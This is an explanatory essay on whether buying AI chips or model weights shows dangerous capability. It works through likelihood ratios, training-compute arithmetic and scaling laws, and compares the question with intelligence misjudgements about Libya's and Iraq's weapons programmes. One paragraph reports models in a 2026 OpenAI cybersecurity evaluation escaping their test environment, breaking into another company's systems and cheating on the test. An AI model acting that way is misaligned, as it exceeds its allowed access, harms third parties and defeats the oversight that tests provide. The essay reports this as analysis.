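# Whether acquiring compute and model weights indicates dangerous AI capability

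## What it means to infer capability from an acquisition

Inferring capability from an acquisition means judging what an organisation can do with artificial intelligence (AI) from the inputs it has obtained. Inputs are the things used to make or run an AI system, such as computer chips, data, skill and the files of a finished model. An organisation may buy, rent, download, copy or steal them. Officials reason from inputs because a purchase leaves invoices and customs records, sometimes years before outsiders can test what the buyer has made.

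Suppose a firm unknown to the government buys 10,000 AI chips, and an official has to say what the firm can now do.

In 2021, Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, began buying thousands of graphics processors from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a side project. Acquaintances thought it was a hobby. When he described his plan for a 10,000-chip cluster, "we didn't take him seriously," one business partner told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Liang's AI company DeepSeek, describes the cluster he built with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. DeepSeek later released DeepSeek-R1, a model that excels at step-by-step reasoning.

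Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is a less clear case. In three years it went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming business to one of Asia's largest buyers of advanced US chips. Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* describes trade records showing more than $4 billion in purchases from Nvidia. US officials suspect Megaspeed helped pass restricted chips to buyers in China. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Department of Commerce confirmed that an inquiry Commerce opened in 2024 had become a criminal investigation. They announced no charges against the company, which says it takes compliance seriously and has hired a US law firm to review it.

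Megaspeed was the bigger worry by size of order, but those trade records don't show whether it could train a model or wanted to. High-Flyer's smaller order led to a well-known model. That case is a poor basis for generalising, because magazines seldom profile firms that buy chips and produce nothing with them.

### How developers make and run a model

A general-purpose AI model, which can write, translate, program and answer questions, is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The model's weights are the numbers that record those strengths, and training consists of finding good values for them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into stages. Developers first gather and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model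 works through billions or trillions of these, and when it makes mistakes an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model, training it further on a chosen set of examples at a small fraction of the original cost, and reward it for good answers and penalise it for bad ones. Then they connect it to other software, such as a chat window, filters and web access.

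Running a finished model, which is called inference, also requires chips. It requires more than it once did because many recent models work through a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. So the firm with 10,000 chips might be training a model or serving somebody else's model to many customers, and its chip order would look the same in either case.

Compute means both the chips and the calculations they perform. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, and training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model, as distinct from the speed at which chips perform them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of a single A100 chip, which at its rated 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Ten thousand of them would perform 1.9 × 10^24 in a week and need a little over five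 weeks to reach 10^25, the compute threshold (an amount of training compute above which a rule applies) in the EU AI Act. Real chips are slower than their rating. An and colleagues measured 220 trillion operations a second on their A100s in a standard test. At that speed the same ten thousand chips would need more than seven weeks, and a real training run loses further time while chips wait for data and for one another.

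Data can be text and images from the internet or the outputs of another model. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and it lets a developer cheaply reproduce much of the stronger model's ability. Weights are a file that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model, and the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download that file. Producing the weights took compute, data and skill that someone else has already supplied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of the resources for a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars for a developer starting from nothing. Leading systems form the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

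Skill is the hardest input for outsiders to observe. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Skill affects compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Even before training, developers need skill to get the machines to work together. High-Flyer's engineers bought a version of the A100 server that gave about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's own reference machine for 60% of the price. To make the cheaper servers worthwhile, they wrote their own software for communication between chips, file storage and scheduling. In a 2023 interview that Fortune (2025) quotes, Liang compared the purchase to buying a piano, which takes both money and "a group of people who are eager to play music on it."

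### Having, building, using, intending

People discussing a firm that has acquired chips often conflate four claims: that it has the inputs, that it could build a model, that it could do harm with one, and that it intends to. Some of these can be true while others are false. A company that rents out computers has the inputs but may employ nobody who could train a model. A small group that downloads open weights may be unable to build a model but quite able to use one. A university laboratory may build an excellent model but have neither the means nor the wish to hurt anyone with it.

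Capability is what a given actor can reliably accomplish with what it has, so it belongs to an actor with a model rather than to the model alone. A dangerous capability is the ability to cause large-scale harm with an AI system, for example through cyberattack or help with weapons. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes this using ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as money, expertise, materials, premises and staff. A state programme already has most of the rungs, a novice has few, and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same model might therefore take the state over the gate but leave the novice far below it.

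Researchers measure the help as uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, and uplift depends heavily on the task. In one biology study that CSIS reports, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants attempted the laboratory work itself, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed the multistage task. The trial used models from the middle of 2025, so it is weak evidence of what stronger models would do now. Still, someone who can write a plan cannot necessarily carry it out.

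This applies less well to computer intrusion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS describes the models as carrying out much of the attack by themselves, and treats the episode as a loss of control. The attack required neither a skilled human attacker nor an owner who intended harm. When a model can carry out most of an attack itself, possessing the model comes much closer to having the capability than it does in biology.

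An official who reports that a firm could do harm has not estimated how likely it is to try, so intent needs separate evidence. Heim and Koessler list the capacity of malicious actors and their willingness as separate factors in how much risk a capable model brings. A purchase may be slight evidence of willingness, since a buyer that hides behind shell companies presumably has something to hide. But it may be hiding a plan to evade export rules for profit, which is an offence but very different from an attack.

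### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument from an acquisition to a dangerous capability has four premises:

1. The actor has the input.
2. Systems of the dangerous kind depend on that input.
3. The actor can turn the input into a working system.
4. That system would be dangerous in the actor's hands.

Evidence can fail at any of these steps. Even possession, which seems the easiest to establish, is often uncertain for chips. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* relays a Straits Times report that Indonesian police raided a local Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of server racks with the processors gone. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that many of the chips had gone on to China. If these allegations are right, the purchase was real but any resulting capability arose elsewhere. Rental can also separate the buyer from the user, and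 does so lawfully. The owner of a data centre may never train a model, while a customer abroad trains one without buying any chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a US government rule from November 2026 meant to stop companies in China and other restricted places from using advanced US chips remotely through overseas data centres.

Whether a dangerous system requires a particular input depends partly on how the actor obtains the system. Training a large model from scratch takes a large stock of chips, but downloading the weights of an existing one does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that what to monitor depends on which models already exist. If no dangerous model exists yet, creating one requires pre-training, which is the easiest activity to monitor because it uses the most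 compute. If capable models exist that lack only some specific dangerous skill, fine-tuning is the activity to monitor. Once a dangerous model is widely available, monitoring may have to extend to inference.

Chips also have many harmless uses, and an owner can later change how it uses them. High-Flyer already used AI in its trading. An and colleagues explain that they designed the 2021 cluster mainly for models with fewer than a billion weights, small by later standards, and added faster links between the chips when large language models arrived. An inspector with a complete inventory in 2021 could reasonably have reported a modest programme.

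Outside observers usually can't tell whether an actor has turned the parts it acquired into a working system. A US presidential commission, in *Case Study: Libya* (2005), called the habit of equating procurement with capability "a fundamental analytical error". Even for a finished model, the link between compute and risk is indirect. Heim and Koessler describe training compute as correlated with the model's average error on test data, that error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect.

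Moderate doubts about each step in such a chain add up quickly. Suppose, hypothetically, that an official is 80% sure of possession and 80% sure of each later step given the ones before it. With four steps in total, the conclusion has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

### How far a purchase should move the estimate

An official seldom has such percentages to hand. What he can often estimate is how common a purchase is among organisations of different kinds, and the likelihood ratio makes use of that. It is how much more often a piece of evidence appears when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper about false positives in science, has a phrase for what matters here, "evidence lives in the denominator": a sign that turns up just as often when the hypothesis is false carries no weight, however many instances one collects. *Evidential Value in ANOVA-Regression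 Results in Scientific Integrity Studies* (2014) sets out the rule for applying the ratio, in its case for committees that look into suspected fabrication of research:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 organisations can build a dangerous system, so before any evidence, the probability that a given organisation can do so is 1%. All 10 buy a large cluster of chips, and so do 90 of the other 990. All 10 also download an open-weight model, and so do 900 of the other 990.

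| What the official learns | Among the 10 capable | Among the 990 others | Likelihood ratio | Probability of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It bought a large cluster | 10 | 90 | 11 | 10% |
| It downloaded an open-weight model | 10 | 900 | 1.1 | about 1.1% |
| It has no large cluster | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0% |
| It has downloaded no such model | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0% |

For the cluster, the likelihood ratio is 100% (10 of 10 capable organisations) divided by 9.1% (90 of the 990 others), which is 11. Odds of 1 to 99 therefore become 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, which is a probability of 10%. Counting gives the same result, since 10 of the 100 organisations that bought clusters are capable. For the download, the ratio is 100% divided by 90.9%, or 1.1, so the official's probability rises only from 1% to about 1.1%.

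Compute and model weights are both necessary to build the dangerous system, but an organisation can have both and still be unable to build it. A necessary input can be very weak evidence of dangerous capability if nearly every harmless organisation has it too. Here, one input is ten times stronger evidence than the other, entirely because a tenth as many harmless organisations have it.

Lacking the download clears an organisation as surely as lacking the cluster does, even though having the download was almost no evidence of capability. But the official can clear only 90 organisations for lacking the download, compared with 900 for lacking the cluster.

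The probability falls to zero only if the input is truly necessary and the official would know about any purchase. Suppose one of the ten capable organisations manages without a large cluster. Then 901 organisations have no cluster and one of them is capable, so the probability falls only to about 0.1%. Or suppose all ten need the cluster, but half of all purchases escape notice. A recorded purchase still means a 10% chance of capability. But 5 of the 950 organisations with no recorded purchase are capable, so a blank record lowers the estimate only from 1% to about 0.5%. Patchy monitoring therefore weakens the evidence from a blank record far more than the evidence from a recorded purchase. Low training compute can also be weak evidence of safety, because developers keep getting more out of the same compute. For that reason, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (2026), a proposal for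 sorting AI systems into tiers, would let training compute set "a floor, not a ceiling". High compute could put a system in a stricter tier, but low compute could not remove it from a tier where other tests had placed it.

The starting figure of 1% matters as much as the ratio and is easier to get wrong. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that an AI-essay detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and machine essays can give misleading probabilities in a class where only one essay in a hundred comes from a machine. An analyst who has only studied known AI laboratories can make a similar mistake when assessing an unknown firm, because among those laboratories a big order of chips nearly always led to a big model.

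An analyst can also easily count one purchase several times, because a customs entry, a supplier's invoice and a photograph of the data centre may all concern the same cluster. Multiplying the odds by 11 for each record raises the probability to 93%, when it should still be 10%. *Phantom Evidence* makes the general point that findings which share a source should count as fewer findings.

### When a probability justifies action

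Whether a ten per cent chance that the firm is dangerous is enough to justify acting depends on the losses from a false alarm and from a missed threat. Call these losses F and M, and let p be the probability that the firm is dangerous. Acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected loss of p × M, so acting has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F / (F + M). *Unsupervised Semi-Parametric Plug-in Likelihood-Ratio Detection for Covert Communications* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden transmissions, states the same standard rule as a minimum likelihood ratio.

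If a missed threat and a false alarm are equally bad, the official should wait until the probability of a threat reaches 50%, and neither acquisition in the example comes close. If a missed threat is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10%, which the cluster just reaches. The download would justify action only if a missed threat were at least 90 times as bad. At 1,000 times, the threshold falls to 0.1%, below the 1% that the official started with, so he should act against all 1,000 organisations without any evidence. People who argue from catastrophe sometimes reach this conclusion, but it is usually better to look for an action that does less harm if the alarm is false.

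F, the harm of acting against a harmless firm, depends on the action taken. Suppose that missing a threat does 1,000 units of harm, an invented figure. A letter asking the seller for its records might do a harmless firm 1 unit of harm, so it is worth sending if the probability of a threat is about 0.1%. A seizure that would do a harmless firm 500 units of harm needs a probability above 33%. The Megaspeed inquiry escalated in a similar way. According to the Department of Justice, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed on site with Singaporean officers that June, before prosecutors took the lead. Heim and Koessler recommend the same approach for rules based on training compute, with crude metrics triggering light, reversible duties such as notification and testing, and heavier measures waiting for better evidence.

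People can agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about the harms of acting too early or too late. In a November 2026 letter quoted by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell complained that the Commerce Department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

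M should include only the harm that acting would prevent. Customs officers can still stop a shipment of chips. A developer cannot recall model weights it has released, and confiscating one firm's copy prevents very little harm if the firm can download another.

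## When weapons analysts equated buying with building

On 19 December 2003, Libya announced that it would give up its efforts to make nuclear and chemical weapons, and inspectors arrived the following month. US intelligence agencies had spent years tracking Libya's purchases and estimating what it could make from them. In *Case Study: Libya*, a presidential commission compared those estimates with what the inspectors found and judged the agencies' work mostly a success. The agencies had known what nuclear equipment Libya owned but misjudged what Libya could do with it.

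### Libya's centrifuges

Only a small share of natural uranium is the form that sustains a chain reaction. Gas centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Each machine raises it only slightly, so an enrichment plant joins hundreds or thousands of them in groups called cascades. Libya bought centrifuges, uranium gas and eventually weapon designs through a smuggling network built by A. Q. Khan, a senior figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme.

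Before 1999, analysts doubted that Libya could do much with centrifuge technology or uranium, because it lacked high-technology industry and trained scientists and was under sanctions. A 1999 National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of US intelligence agencies, put the earliest date for a Libyan nuclear weapon at 2015. According to the commission, the agencies had learned by 2000 that the network was shipping centrifuge technology to Libya. After the news of foreign help, the 2001 estimate moved the date to 2007. Inspections later confirmed the agencies' reports about uranium gas and about uranium ore concentrate from Niger.

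The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, later reconstructed what Libya had done with its purchases. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) gives this history:

| What Libya acquired | What Libya did with it |
|---|---|
| 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate, 1978–81 | Kept nearly all of it in storage |
| A plant for processing uranium, bought in the 1980s | Partly assembled it and never ran it |
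| 20 older-model centrifuges and parts for 200 more, 1997 | Tested one successfully by October 2000, then began cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines and finished none |
| About 2 tonnes of uranium gas, 2000–01 | Put none of it through a centrifuge, by its own account |
| An order for 10,000 newer centrifuges, placed after two samples came in 2000 | Received parts in bulk from December 2002, but none of the rotating parts |
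| Documents on weapon design, 2001–02 | Did no work on them, by its own account |

The three cascades would have held 92 machines if Libya had finished them. When its order for 10,000 became public, Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that he was surprised by "the sheer size of what they were trying to acquire." An order that large is good evidence of ambition, but Libya needed only money and a willing seller to place it.

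Libya said it never fed uranium into the centrifuges, but inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on some of the equipment. Libya said the traces had come with the equipment from abroad. After testing centrifuge components from Pakistan, the IAEA concluded that this explanation was consistent with its findings. About much of the rest of the program's history, it said only that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings. The IAEA uses this weaker phrase when it lacks the records to confirm a claim but has found nothing credible against it.

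The third of the four premises in the argument from acquisition to dangerous capability failed in Libya's case, because Libya could not turn what it had bought into a working system. The second held, since enrichment by this route requires centrifuges. The fourth would probably have held too, because Libya confirmed that it had wanted weapons. The first was weaker than it looked because the rotating parts were missing. In 2004, a new National Intelligence Estimate acknowledged that the 2007 date had been unrealistic and had ignored the difficulties the Libyans faced.

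The news about Khan was mainly evidence for the first premise. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst in 1999 gave Libya a 20% chance of getting the equipment and a 10% chance of making it work once it had it, or 2% overall. Proof of the shipments would raise the chance that Libya got the equipment to nearly 100%, and the overall chance to about 10%. To reach 50% overall, the analyst would also have to raise the chance of making the equipment work from 10% to about 50%, but shipping records contain very little evidence about the skill of Libyan engineers.

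The analysts did attach conditions to the date. The 2001 estimate assumed foreign help both in producing the uranium and in developing the weapon, and the CIA warned in 2002 that technical problems could lengthen the timetable. The network did provide foreign help, supplying designs and a precision machine workshop as well as parts, so analysts had some reason to raise the second figure.

### What a country can absorb

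The value of such help depends on how much of it a country's industry and scientists can use. Hart and Kile call this "technical absorption capacity" in *Libya's renunciation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and ballistic missiles*. They conclude that Libya had so little of this capacity that Khan's short cuts did not bring the country appreciably closer to a nuclear weapon.

A Libyan official had come to much the same view in 1984, when Khan first offered to sell centrifuge technology. He thought the scientific and industrial demands were too great, and Libya turned the offer down. Crail's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* reports that Libya told the IAEA about these early contacts only after members of the network had given inspectors an account that differed from Libya's. A foreign expert helped Libyan technicians with centrifuges from the early 1980s until 1992,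 but they never got one running. A UN embargo accounts for some of the later delay. Still, by the end of 2000, after nearly twenty years of effort, Libya had successfully tested one centrifuge, and that record was a better guide to the next few years than the size of its order.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), nearly all of the equipment in Libya's programme came from abroad. The imports made the programme easier to detect, but they were also a sign of how little Libya could make for itself. A country with strong engineering firms would import less and be harder to detect, even though it would be much closer to a weapon.

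The weapon designs were the easiest part to pass on. Much of the network's sensitive information was electronic, and the IAEA was disturbed by how easily it could spread. But the agency also concluded that Libya lacked the means to design or manufacture weapon components. Using stolen model weights requires no comparable manufacturing step, only suitable hardware to run them.

### Why analysts made the mistake

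The commission blamed the mistake partly on collectors having gathered a disproportionate amount of intelligence about procurement, which may have led analysts to give it too much weight. The commission's companion chapter, *Case Study: Iraq*, gives a clearer example of the volume of collection misleading analysts. From 2001 through 2002, US agencies more than doubled their imaging of suspected Iraqi weapons sites. Analysts did not know how far the coverage had grown, so they interpreted the pictures as showing new activity on the ground, when much of the apparent increase may have come only from taking more pictures.

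Many technical analysts also had little training or experience in judging systems integration, or getting separate parts to work together. They knew too little about the universities, factories and economy that a weapons programme relies on. Their employers rewarded them for reporting current intelligence, and reporting a new shipment is much quicker than studying another country's engineers.

The estimates also gave dates by which Libya "could" complete a warhead, but no indication of how likely it was to do so by then. "Could by 2007" is compatible with a probability of 60% or of 1%, and an official deciding whether the threat justifies a costly response needs to know which.

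The estimates also left out politics. Political analysts had noticed that Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was trying to repair relations with the West, and that renouncing his weapons would be a natural next step. They did not feel able to predict this firmly because Libya was still buying components, which made its intentions as well as its capability harder to judge. In July 2003, at the analysts' request, a CIA team that tested alternative hypotheses published a paper on the possibility, five months before Gaddafi renounced the weapons.

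Analysts made a similar but smaller error with Libya's chemical weapons. They estimated from its production capacity and access to ingredients that it had made at most about 100 tonnes of mustard agent. Libya declared about 24 tonnes, although Hart and Kile report that it also held more than 3,000 tonnes of precursor chemicals. The analysts underestimated the number of bombs. They expected about 1,000 of one size, and Libya declared more than 3,500 of various kinds, all of them empty.

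### Money and materials without a weapon

A country or group can have both equipment and trained people and still fail to build a weapon. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that collecting the information and expertise for a biological weapon does not guarantee success, because much also depends on how a programme organises and manages its work and on the social setting in which its staff share what they know. She examined the large Soviet and US programmes and smaller ones, including those of South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect. She found that the same kinds of organisational obstacle held back large and small programmes.

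Buying materials does not ensure that a programme can build a weapon, partly because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of a book on the subject, describes the book's account of how this knowledge spreads. Laboratories routinely adapt written protocols and rarely record the changes, so a protocol usually reaches a new laboratory along with a researcher who can demonstrate it. Secrecy makes this harder because a covert programme limits what its members tell one another, and therefore what they can learn.

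Fear can have a similar effect. Eden and colleagues also discuss Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's research on why Iraq and Libya failed to build nuclear weapons. In both countries, scientists and officials who feared the dictator gave him unrealistic accounts of their progress and timetables. A foreign agency that intercepted one of those reports would have had excellent evidence of the dictator's beliefs but poor evidence of his laboratories' capabilities.

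These obstacles do not always prevent a weapon. Soviet scientists worked under rigid central planning, political interference and heavy secrecy, and some faked their results, but the programme still produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. A rich state that makes a programme a high priority can apparently succeed despite a great deal of waste. By contrast, the US programme suffered from divided management and low priority, and remained weak. Bad organisation evidently stopped Aum from making biological weapons, but it still made the nerve agent that it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

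Newer tools may also reduce the need for hands-on experience. In her introduction to the reviews, Eden asks, without answering, whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument will hold for gene editing, which became much easier as the book was nearing completion. Trials that measure how much AI helps novices in the laboratory address a similar question.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

US analysts made a different mistake about Iraq when they misjudged what a purchase was for. In 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright, 2003) traces an order for 60,000 of them, at about $15 each, from a Baghdad trader through a Jordanian company to a factory in China. The factory shipped one container of about 2,000 tubes, which Jordan seized.

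The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for uranium centrifuges. In October 2002, most US agencies accepted this as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for banned weapons, found no attempt to rebuild the programme after 1991. It thought Iraq most likely wanted the tubes for small artillery rockets.

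Before the war, every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts concluded from this that Iraq wanted them for that purpose. They should have asked how much more likely a centrifuge programme was to order such tubes than a rocket programme. Specialists at the Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for rockets. The commission points out that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The order was therefore what one would expect from a country making more of those rockets.

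The army's experts on conventional weapons had nevertheless advised that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, without knowing the specifications of the Iraqi rocket or of the Italian one that Iraq had copied. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

Analysts also misread the size and price of the order. According to Albright, the CIA inferred from the enormous quantity that Iraq planned to run tens of thousands of centrifuges. The Department of Energy calculated that Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000, and argued that this was a reason to doubt the centrifuge theory because no country secretly pursuing a bomb had ever operated so many. The October 2002 estimate cited a price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, but an American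 manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for tubes made to a looser standard.

When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story and counted it as evidence for the centrifuge theory. Their suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But if analysts would treat both a confession and a denial as evidence of guilt, they can't learn anything from either.

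The second premise failed because a centrifuge programme did not depend on these tubes and a rocket programme could use them as they were. The first failed for the intercepted order, because Iraq received none of those tubes. The third would have failed as well, since former senior officials told the Survey Group that Iraq could not have restarted a nuclear programme in the conditions of 2002. To learn what the tubes were for, someone had to compare them with the rockets, because even a perfect assessment of Iraqi industry would not have revealed their purpose.

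The rocket explanation did not fully account for why Iraq kept trying to import better tubes while accepting lower-quality local ones for the same rockets. The Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors. It found no sign of a centrifuge design that would have used the tubes.

People still disagree about how far politics influenced the judgement. The agencies settled the matter by voting, and Albright complains that agencies with no knowledge of centrifuges far outnumbered those with some. He adds that senior officials appear to have made their views known before the vote. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on analysts, but it also quotes a Department of Energy analyst who admitted that his department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The department had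 rejected the tubes as evidence but still endorsed the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding, partly because of reports about uranium from Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents.

### When the estimates were too low

Analysts who study weapons purchases can also underestimate a weapons programme. In November 1990, US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq did have such a programme, which was trying several methods of enrichment, and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. The agencies also underestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme. They thought it might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in 1995 Iraq admitted to more than 30,000.

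In Iraq's case, analysts inferred too much from a lack of evidence and badly underestimated how much nuclear work was under way. Iraq was hiding that work, so the failure to detect a programme was weak evidence that none existed. Analysts had not missed a finished weapon, however. By 1990 Iraq had built only a few centrifuges, with foreign help, and it still had no bomb in 1991.

Analysts had underestimated Iraq's programme in 1990, and that surprise influenced their later judgements. In 1997, they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a weapon but admitted that they did not know whether it had started. In 2002, they worried about being caught out again. CIA nuclear analysts later told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed and reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. Iraq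 had in fact stopped, but it had almost no chance of meeting that standard of proof, which made a false alarm much more likely.

Doubts also disappeared as analysts built one judgement on another, a practice the commission calls "layering". One senior analyst recalled that he and his colleagues had been coming to believe that Iraq had few chemical weapons. They changed their minds after reports of mobile biological laboratories, reasoning that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. Those reports came almost entirely from a single informant, who had made up his story.

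### What knowledge of purchases achieved

Procurement intelligence contributed to the mistake about Libya, but it also helped end Libya's programme. By penetrating the Khan network, US agencies learned who was supplying Libya and detected the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge technology there. Seizing its cargo gave definitive proof of a secret enrichment programme. The commission considers that proof a critical factor in Libya's decision to admit inspectors, who soon sent the key equipment and the weapon designs to the United States.

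There are other explanations for Libya's decision. Hart and Kile report that officials in the Bush administration credited their own tough approach to weapons proliferation, while some observers saw the decision as part of a long diplomatic effort to escape sanctions and isolation. The commission suggests that slow progress towards a weapon may have made the programme easier to give up. If so, the intelligence worked partly because Libya was bad at building weapons. A government a year away from a bomb might have reacted very differently to losing one cargo.

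Officials could stop the *BBC China* without knowing whether 2007 or 2015 was the right date. They needed to know its cargo and destination, and records of purchases and shipments are good evidence of both. The seizure in Jordan also didn't depend on what the tubes were for, because UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing them in that way for any purpose. Their purpose mattered a great deal the following year, when, as Albright recounts, the US administration made the tubes central to its case that Iraq was a growing nuclear threat.

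## What a large stock of compute shows

Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges but never finished a cascade of 64. A firm that buys 10,000 AI chips starts from a better position, because the chips arrive finished and run at a speed the manufacturer publishes. An official who knows how many chips the firm has can estimate how much training they could do, and then guess how good the resulting model would be. The training estimate is fairly reliable, but the guess about quality can be wrong by a large factor.

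### From chips to training compute

The training compute that a cluster can deliver is the product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in useful work × seconds of training

Take 10,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. Suppose the chips do useful work 40% of the time (engineers call this share utilisation) and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

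10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This is three and a half times the EU's threshold of 10^25, which the cluster would pass after 29 days.

A purchase record shows the official how many chips were bought and, if it names the product, how fast they are. The product matters because chips differ greatly in speed. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the language model developer Cohere, describes how Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to recognise cats in images. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

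Utilisation and the length of the run depend on what the firm does after the purchase, so the official has to guess them. If utilisation is between 20% and 50% and the run lasts 30 to 200 days, the same chips could deliver anything from 5 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of that 17-fold range comes from the length of the run.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) list two approaches to estimating training compute, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture. A common architecture-based formula is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By this formula, the example cluster's 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP could train a model with 400 billion weights on about 14 trillion tokens. The developer knows N and D, but outsiders usually have to estimate from the hardware until the developer publishes them.

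The hardware calculation is most useful as an upper limit on what a firm could train. With 100 of the same chips, a firm would need almost eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The official can be confident that this firm is not training a frontier model from scratch, unless it also rents compute or has bought chips without his knowledge.

### Scaling laws

Developers buy so many chips because models have improved fairly predictably as training compute has grown. Researchers describe the pattern with scaling laws, which relate training compute to loss, the amount of error in a model's predictions. In the simplest version, the relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

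log(loss) = a + b × log(compute)

Here b is negative, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. If b were −0.05, an invented figure, a tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11%, and another 11% cut would require another tenfold increase. Doubling the compute would cut the loss by only about 3%. An official comparing two firms should therefore care much more about a tenfold difference in their chips than about a twofold one.

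A developer gets these improvements only if it increases the number of weights and the amount of data along with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, mentions estimates that developers will use up all public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032 if their datasets keep growing at the same rate. A developer that runs short of data will get less from extra chips, although it can generate artificial data or buy private data.

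A model's loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but its ability to do a particular task may not improve smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, then performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing marking, which hides gradual progress. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* replies that such marking is often appropriate, since a mathematical answer is either right or wrong. It may also suit many dangerous capabilities, because an attack that nearly works may do no harm. An official could therefore accurately forecast a model's loss and still not know whether the model will make a particular attack feasible.

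### How closely performance follows compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how far compute explains the performance of real models. They collected data on 809 language models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had an estimate of training compute, mostly from the 6 × N × D formula, and a score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, which they corrected for lucky guesses. They then fitted a regression:

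log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

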